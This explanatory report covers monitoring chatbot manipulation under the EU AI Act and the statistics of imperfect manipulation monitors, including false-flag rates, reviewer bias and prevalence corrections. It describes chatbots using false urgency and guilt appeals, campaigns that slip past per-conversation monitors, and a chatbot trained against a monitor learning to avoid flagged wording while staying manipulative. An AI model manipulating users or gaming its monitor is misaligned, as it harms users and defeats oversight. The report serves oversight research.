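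Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions, a system can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if it learned manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it to. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm either. This makes transcripts more valuable as evidence, since they can show behaviour that appears nowhere in the company's plans. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

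The second and third elements are much harder to establish from text because they concern what happened in the user's mind and what the user would have done otherwise. The cue counts in Google DeepMind's experiments were a poor guide to these. Removing the meal-planning app's deadline message for a random half of its users could provide some of the missing evidence.

The harm requirement probably excludes the meal-planning conversation, because one unwanted subscription is unlikely to count as significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone with diabetes to follow a dangerous diet might meet the requirement. The preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

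A fake deadline is still illegal under the EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans rushing consumers into a decision by falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time. This ban doesn't require proof that the user suffered significant harm or would have decided differently. For this tactic, a label such as "false urgency" plus the app's price history could come close to proving a violation. But the codebook would have to separate false deadlines from real ones, which several existing codebooks don't do.

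Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with similar requirements for distorted behaviour and significant harm. A vulnerability label like Sharma and colleagues' could help find conversations worth investigating, but it isn't the same as the legal category. Their scale includes people going through a painful breakup, who may not belong to any group the law names.

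### The Code of Practice

Under a separate set of rules, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing them.

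The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises conversations with many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

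Article 5 covers whether a particular system's techniques distorted someone's decision in a harmful way. The Code also requires companies to look for risks before anyone has been harmed, by assessing what a model could do at scale, including if someone used it to run a campaign. Signatories must test their models as part of that assessment and continue to gather information after release.

Tactic labels can help at both stages by showing whether a new model uses more false claims or guilt appeals than the last one under the same instructions. They can't measure how persuasive the model is, and they could miss the kind of campaign the Code describes. A thousand accounts could each send one polite, factual message tailored to its reader, and a monitor that reads each conversation separately might find nothing to flag.

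## How does labelling error limit oversight at scale?

When manipulation is rare, a monitor that correctly labels 95% of harmless conversations can still be wrong about almost everything it flags, because the 5% it mislabels can far outnumber the manipulative conversations it catches.

### A million conversations

In this illustrative example, a company's chatbot has a million conversations, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are manipulative. That is close to the rate Sharma and colleagues reported for their most common type of severe case. The company's monitor catches 68% of the manipulative conversations, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's average recall across the eight labels in *ChatbotManip*. It correctly leaves 95% of the harmless conversations unflagged, about the specificity Google DeepMind's judge achieved on clear examples.

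| | Manipulative | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 680 | 49,950 | 50,630 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 949,050 | 949,370 |

Only 1.3% of the flags are correct. At three minutes each, checking them all would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person, and 320 manipulative conversations would still go unnoticed.

Better specificity would help much more than better recall. Even a monitor that caught all 1,000 manipulative conversations would have a precision of only 2% if it also flagged 49,950 harmless ones. With recall unchanged and specificity at 99.9%, the monitor would raise 999 false flags, precision would be about 40%, and review would take 84 hours. A company can often raise specificity by flagging only conversations with higher scores, but it will usually lose some recall.

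A specificity of 99.9% is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless conversations, the company would need to test it on 3,000 of them and find no mistakes. Contro and colleagues had people review fewer than a fifth as many conversations. Gemini wrongly flagged nearly three in ten of their harmless conversations. At that rate, it would produce about 300,000 false flags in a million conversations, though everyday conversations should be easier to judge.

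As with OpenAI's classifiers, false flags become more likely as conversations get longer. At a rate of 1% per turn, a harmless 50-turn conversation has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Requiring two flags would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 9%. But errors within a conversation probably aren't independent. If a chatbot's cheerful style triggers one false flag, it may trigger ten, and then requiring a second flag won't help.

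### Why human review doesn't simply fix this

If reviewers were always right, checking all 50,630 flagged conversations would take time but leave only the 680 real cases. If a reviewer instead confirmed 80% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, they would confirm 544 real cases and 999 harmless ones, so only 35% of the confirmed flags would be right.

Even that is probably optimistic. Many false flags will be easy to dismiss, but the monitor also flags the harmless conversations that look most like manipulation, such as those with honest but insistent deadlines. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of the flagged harmless conversations instead of 2%, only 10% of the confirmed flags would be right.

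People and models tend to find the same texts difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that three people had labelled. It classed each text as clear or ambiguous based on whether two of the people agreed, then compared language models' labels with the third person's. The models agreed with that person much less often on ambiguous texts. For most models, small changes to the prompt also affected the labels of ambiguous texts more than those of clear ones.

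Google DeepMind's challenge set consisted entirely of flagged responses, and experts and lay people agreed on them no better than chance. If a company sent such flags to a single reviewer, it would get a definite answer for each one, but a different reviewer might well have given the opposite answer.

Reviewers may also copy the monitor's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in conversations about community issues, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some people worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. For the vaccination conversations, only 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels were chosen by a majority of the people working alone. Among people who saw the suggestions, that figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them.

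GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time, either. People took 54 seconds per text without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of that difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its answers. If reviewers see a manipulation monitor's label, such as "false urgency, 6 out of 10", before they read the conversation, a high confirmation rate may show little about whether the monitor is right.

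### Correcting an estimated rate

A company may only want to know how common manipulation is, without identifying each case. In the example, simply counting flags would give a rate of 5.06%, about 50 times the true one. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

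**estimated rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

The numerator subtracts the 5% of conversations that the monitor would flag if all of them were harmless. The denominator is the difference between the monitor's flag rates for manipulative conversations (68%) and harmless ones (5%). The result is (0.05063 − 0.05) / 0.63, or 0.1%, which is the true share of manipulative conversations.

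However, the top line is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so a small mistake about specificity changes the answer completely:

| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected rate | Manipulative conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | −0.7% | −7,000 |
| 95% (correct) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 95.5% | 0.9% | 8,900 |

The company would need labels for about 7,300 harmless conversations to estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, and about 1.8 million to narrow the corrected rate to between 0.05% and 0.15%. If the company instead ignored the monitor and had people label a random sample, about 15,000 conversations would be enough to narrow the rate to the same range, assuming the people made no mistakes.

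The correction can produce impossible results in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommended films and products that weren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Because a rate can't be negative, some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific peer review. A company that did this and assumed a specificity of 94.5% would report that its chatbot never manipulates anyone, when it should conclude that its monitor can't measure the rate.

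The correction also fails if a monitor flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that their company built to take food and drink orders. Its automated pass-or-fail check found no failures in 100 test conversations, but human review found 23 distinct defects. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags, because a check that misses everything gives the same result however many defects there are.

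The method works much better for common labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled items were enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width might be useful for a staged test in which a third of replies contain a manipulative cue, but it is too wide for measuring a rate of 0.1%.

Correcting the number of flagged conversations for labelling error also requires the monitor's recall and specificity to be the same in real use as in the test. A monitor might wrongly flag 5% of sales conversations but almost no requests for help with code. If a company measured the monitor's specificity on sales conversations and used it to correct the count for all conversations, it would subtract too many false flags.

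### Correcting the monitor with a random sample

There is a way to correct the count without knowing recall or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a random sample of human labels to measure how far a model's average is off. For the million conversations, it would work like this:

1. The monitor labels every conversation and flags 5.06%.
2. People label a random 10,000 of the same conversations. Suppose they find 10 manipulative ones, while the monitor flags 506.
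3. The monitor has overcounted by 496 in 10,000, or 4.96 percentage points.
4. Subtracting this from 5.06% gives an estimate of 0.10%.

The method requires a random sample and correct human labels, but the monitor doesn't have to be accurate, or even make the same kind of error everywhere.

In this example, though, the monitor makes the estimate less precise. People found 10 cases in 10,000 conversations, which already gave a rate of 0.1% with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 0.43 points, seven times as large, because the number of false flags in the sample varies by chance much more than the number of real cases.

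*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the monitor's labels less weight when they are poor. Here, the best weight would be about 1% of the original, so the company would rely almost entirely on human labels. If the monitor's specificity were 99.9%, using it would reduce the margin of error as much as having people label about 38% more conversations.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for social science in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. This method also lets the team select some conversations for human labelling at higher rates than others. A statistical model first predicts the human label from the monitor's output and other information, such as the topic. For each conversation that people label, the method then adds the prediction's error, divided by that conversation's chance of being selected. If the chance was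 5%, the error is multiplied by 20.

The company could label 2,500 flagged conversations and 7,500 unflagged ones. It would expect to find about 34 manipulative conversations in the first group, each representing about 20, and two or three in the second, each representing about 127. The margin of error would be slightly below 0.05 percentage points. A simple random sample would need more than 18,000 labels to match that. Without the unflagged group, the company would never learn about the 320 cases that its monitor missed.

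Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets, with 100 human labels in each. For misinformation, the language model was right 78% of the time, but its uncorrected estimate of the prevalence of misinformation was off by nine percentage points. The corrected estimates were right on average, with a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the correction again removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely better than the 5.0 for the human labels alone.

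*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reached similar conclusions about studies that test for relationships in labelled text. Researchers using uncorrected model labels would find a nonexistent effect 30% to 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Corrections greatly reduced this rate. But once researchers had 1,000 human labels, using those alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed effects.

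*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that a company can also get more from the same human labels by keeping the model's probability for each answer instead of only its yes or no. Converting a monitor's answers into flags removes the difference between a "yes" at 51% and a "yes" at 99%.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods correct the monitor towards the human labels, so they can't remove the labellers' own bias. Suppose the labellers of the company's sample catch 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly label 2% of harmless ones, perhaps because they count every deadline as false urgency. Their labels would give a rate of about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around 2.1%, making the wrong rate look more certain.

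Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested the effect of labelling errors in simulations where they knew the right answers. They estimated how strongly a label depended on another variable. For manipulation, a comparable question would be whether it is more common with older users. When they used ordinary labellers' answers to correct a model, the estimates were badly wrong, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Combining two labellers' answers didn't help because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

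They propose having an expert settle some of the cases. In the main simulations, ordinary labellers reviewed 10% of the items, and an expert reviewed 10% or 25% of those. This brought the average error close to zero, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value, as intended. The expert can concentrate on disagreements but must also check some items on which the labellers agree, to find mistakes they share.

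If the expert is biased too, the estimate will have the same bias. Chew and Williams therefore define the right answer for a subjective label as whatever the expert procedure would decide. A company using their method could estimate how often its experts would call a conversation manipulative, which may differ from how often its users were manipulated.

Researchers can do without trusted human labels, but only by assuming more about the errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels for each item and assumes that their errors are independent once the true label and the item's recorded features are known. If three language models all misunderstood reciprocity, that assumption would fail unless the researchers had recorded whatever caused the shared mistake.

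### Which uses can tolerate these errors?

The same monitor can be good enough for one purpose and unacceptable for another:

| Use | Errors it can tolerate | Errors that do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding conversations to read | Many false flags | Missing a whole type of manipulation |
| Comparing model versions | Errors that are equally common for both versions | Errors that are more common for one version |
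| Training a model | Some random errors | The same mistake in many conversations |
| Intervening in a conversation | A few false flags, or more if the step is mild | Blocking helpful replies |
| Penalising a company | Almost none | A false flag that nobody has checked |

A monitor with a precision of 1.3% can still help researchers find cases. If they read 1,000 flagged conversations, which would take 50 hours, they would expect to find about 13 manipulative ones, compared with one if they read 1,000 chosen at random. They can learn how the chatbot manipulates people without reading all 50,630 flagged conversations, but they can't learn about tactics that the monitor never detects.

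An inaccurate monitor can also be used to compare model versions if its error rates stay the same. But suppose an update makes the chatbot mention genuine deadlines more often, which lowers the monitor's specificity from 95% to 94.5%. The share of flagged conversations would rise by half a percentage point, with no change in manipulation. If the update instead doubled the amount of manipulation, the share would rise by only 0.06 points. In ordinary conversations, a small change in style can therefore raise the flagged share much more than a large increase in manipulation does.

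Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when language models judged two small models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction widened that gap to 33 points when it used the same estimates of the judge's error rates for both models. Neither confidence interval included zero, so both wrong results appeared statistically significant.

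The judge was much worse at assessing the first model's answers than the second's, so shared error rates were wrong for both. Using separate human labels for each model with a method like *PPI++* identified the right winner but overestimated the gap, putting it at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before comparing them. For manipulation, this is easier in staged tests, where researchers can give both versions the same tasks and produce enough manipulative replies to measure recall.

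Training a chatbot against the monitor is riskier, because the chatbot learns from the monitor's consistent mistakes. If a company penalised the chatbot for every flagged conversation, almost 99% of the penalties would be for harmless conversations. Random mistakes would mostly make learning slower and less reliable. But if many of the false flags were for mentioning real deadlines, the chatbot could learn not to mention deadlines at all, even to users who need to know them. Training against a monitor can also teach a chatbot to avoid the flagged wording without making it any less manipulative.

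Intervening in a live conversation affects an individual user, so errors no longer cancel out. The example monitor would interrupt about 73 harmless conversations for each manipulative one. That might be acceptable if the monitor only showed a small link to the app's price history, which an honest seller could also offer. Blocking replies with so many false alarms would be hard to justify, especially in conversations about medicine or a crisis.

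Penalties need the strongest evidence. Suppose an AI company suspends any app whose chatbot receives more than 400 flags. An honest app with 10,000 harmless conversations would get about 500 flags and be suspended, while a small app that manipulated every user in 500 conversations would get about 340 and stay active. Using the share of conversations flagged would fix this problem, but an honest app that often mentions real deadlines could still look dishonest. The company should check the conversations and the facts behind them before punishing anyone.

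### What designers can do

A monitor could record observable features first, then classify the message as manipulative or not. For "This price ends tonight", it would record that the chatbot mentioned a deadline and that the user had just asked for time to think. A separate rule would use these features and the price history to determine whether the message is manipulative. The company could then change its rule about genuine deadlines without relabelling every conversation.

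Earlier studies of phishing emails and chatbot replies found that people agree well when labelling features such as explicit deadlines and apologies. But those studies didn't test whether recording such features separately makes a manipulation monitor's final verdicts more accurate.

The ordering agent shows what can go wrong when the categories don't fit the problems. Its LLM judge scored conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 114 test conversations, the judge's notes described a problem with confirming an order or tracking the shopping cart, and in 113 of them it recorded the problem under "brand voice". The automated pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores, so none of the problems counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, but that alone wouldn't connect the scores to the check.

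Checking claims against facts could remove many false flags with little effort. If three-quarters of the 49,950 false flags were for genuine deadlines, an automatic check of the price database could clear all of those. Precision would rise from 1.3% to about 5%, and review time would fall from 2,500 hours to about 660. This wouldn't help with guilt trips or flattery, because there may be no record to check.

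Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how AI can help people check facts. AI assistance made people more accurate, but showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A reviewer of the meal-planning conversation might therefore do better with the price history and the full transcript than with the monitor's score.

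A second stage of review could help if its mistakes differed from the first stage's. If a second model read all the flags, kept 90% of the real cases and cleared 95% of the false ones, precision would rise to about 20%, although overall recall would fall from 68% to 61%. If the second model shared many of the first one's mistakes and cleared only half of the false flags, precision would be 2.4%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so the lower precision is a real possibility.

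Zhang and colleagues reviewed one batch of their test conversations in two stages. The first stage raised 147 suspected problems, and the second tried to refute each one, confirming 85 and explicitly rejecting 22. A second review can therefore remove many doubtful findings, but the study had no independent answers to check the 85 against.

A monitor could also leave disputed cases unlabelled and send them to people. Researchers have tested this on related tasks. Jain and colleagues found that dividing fact-checking between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a content moderation model would be wrong. This second model balanced accuracy against the cost of human review better than existing measures of uncertainty did.

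A classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases people dispute. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a moderation model could be more confident about posts on which people disagreed more. Sending reviewers only the model's low-confidence cases could therefore keep them from seeing satire, coded language and other posts that most need human judgement. A manipulation monitor might similarly classify a guilt appeal as wrong with high confidence when informed people were evenly divided about it.

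The alternative is to predict human disagreement directly. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) evaluates routing methods by how well they identify the quarter of posts on which human raters disagreed most. To do the same for manipulation, researchers would need datasets that keep each rater's label. A company would also have to report how many conversations its monitor left undecided, because otherwise it could raise its reported precision by abstaining on the difficult ones.

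Reporting uncertainty has better support than most of these measures, because researchers have tested the corrections and their confidence intervals in simulations and on real datasets. Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, how the team measured the judge's errors, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. Teams that check their figures every week also need intervals designed for repeated checks, because ordinary intervals lose their guarantee if a team keeps looking at the results and stops when they seem good enough.

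If a company labelled a random 10,000 of the million conversations and found 10 manipulative ones, it could report a rate of 0.1%, with an interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. It should add that this interval covers only sampling error. If its labellers counted truthful mentions of deadlines as manipulation, the true rate could be well outside the interval.
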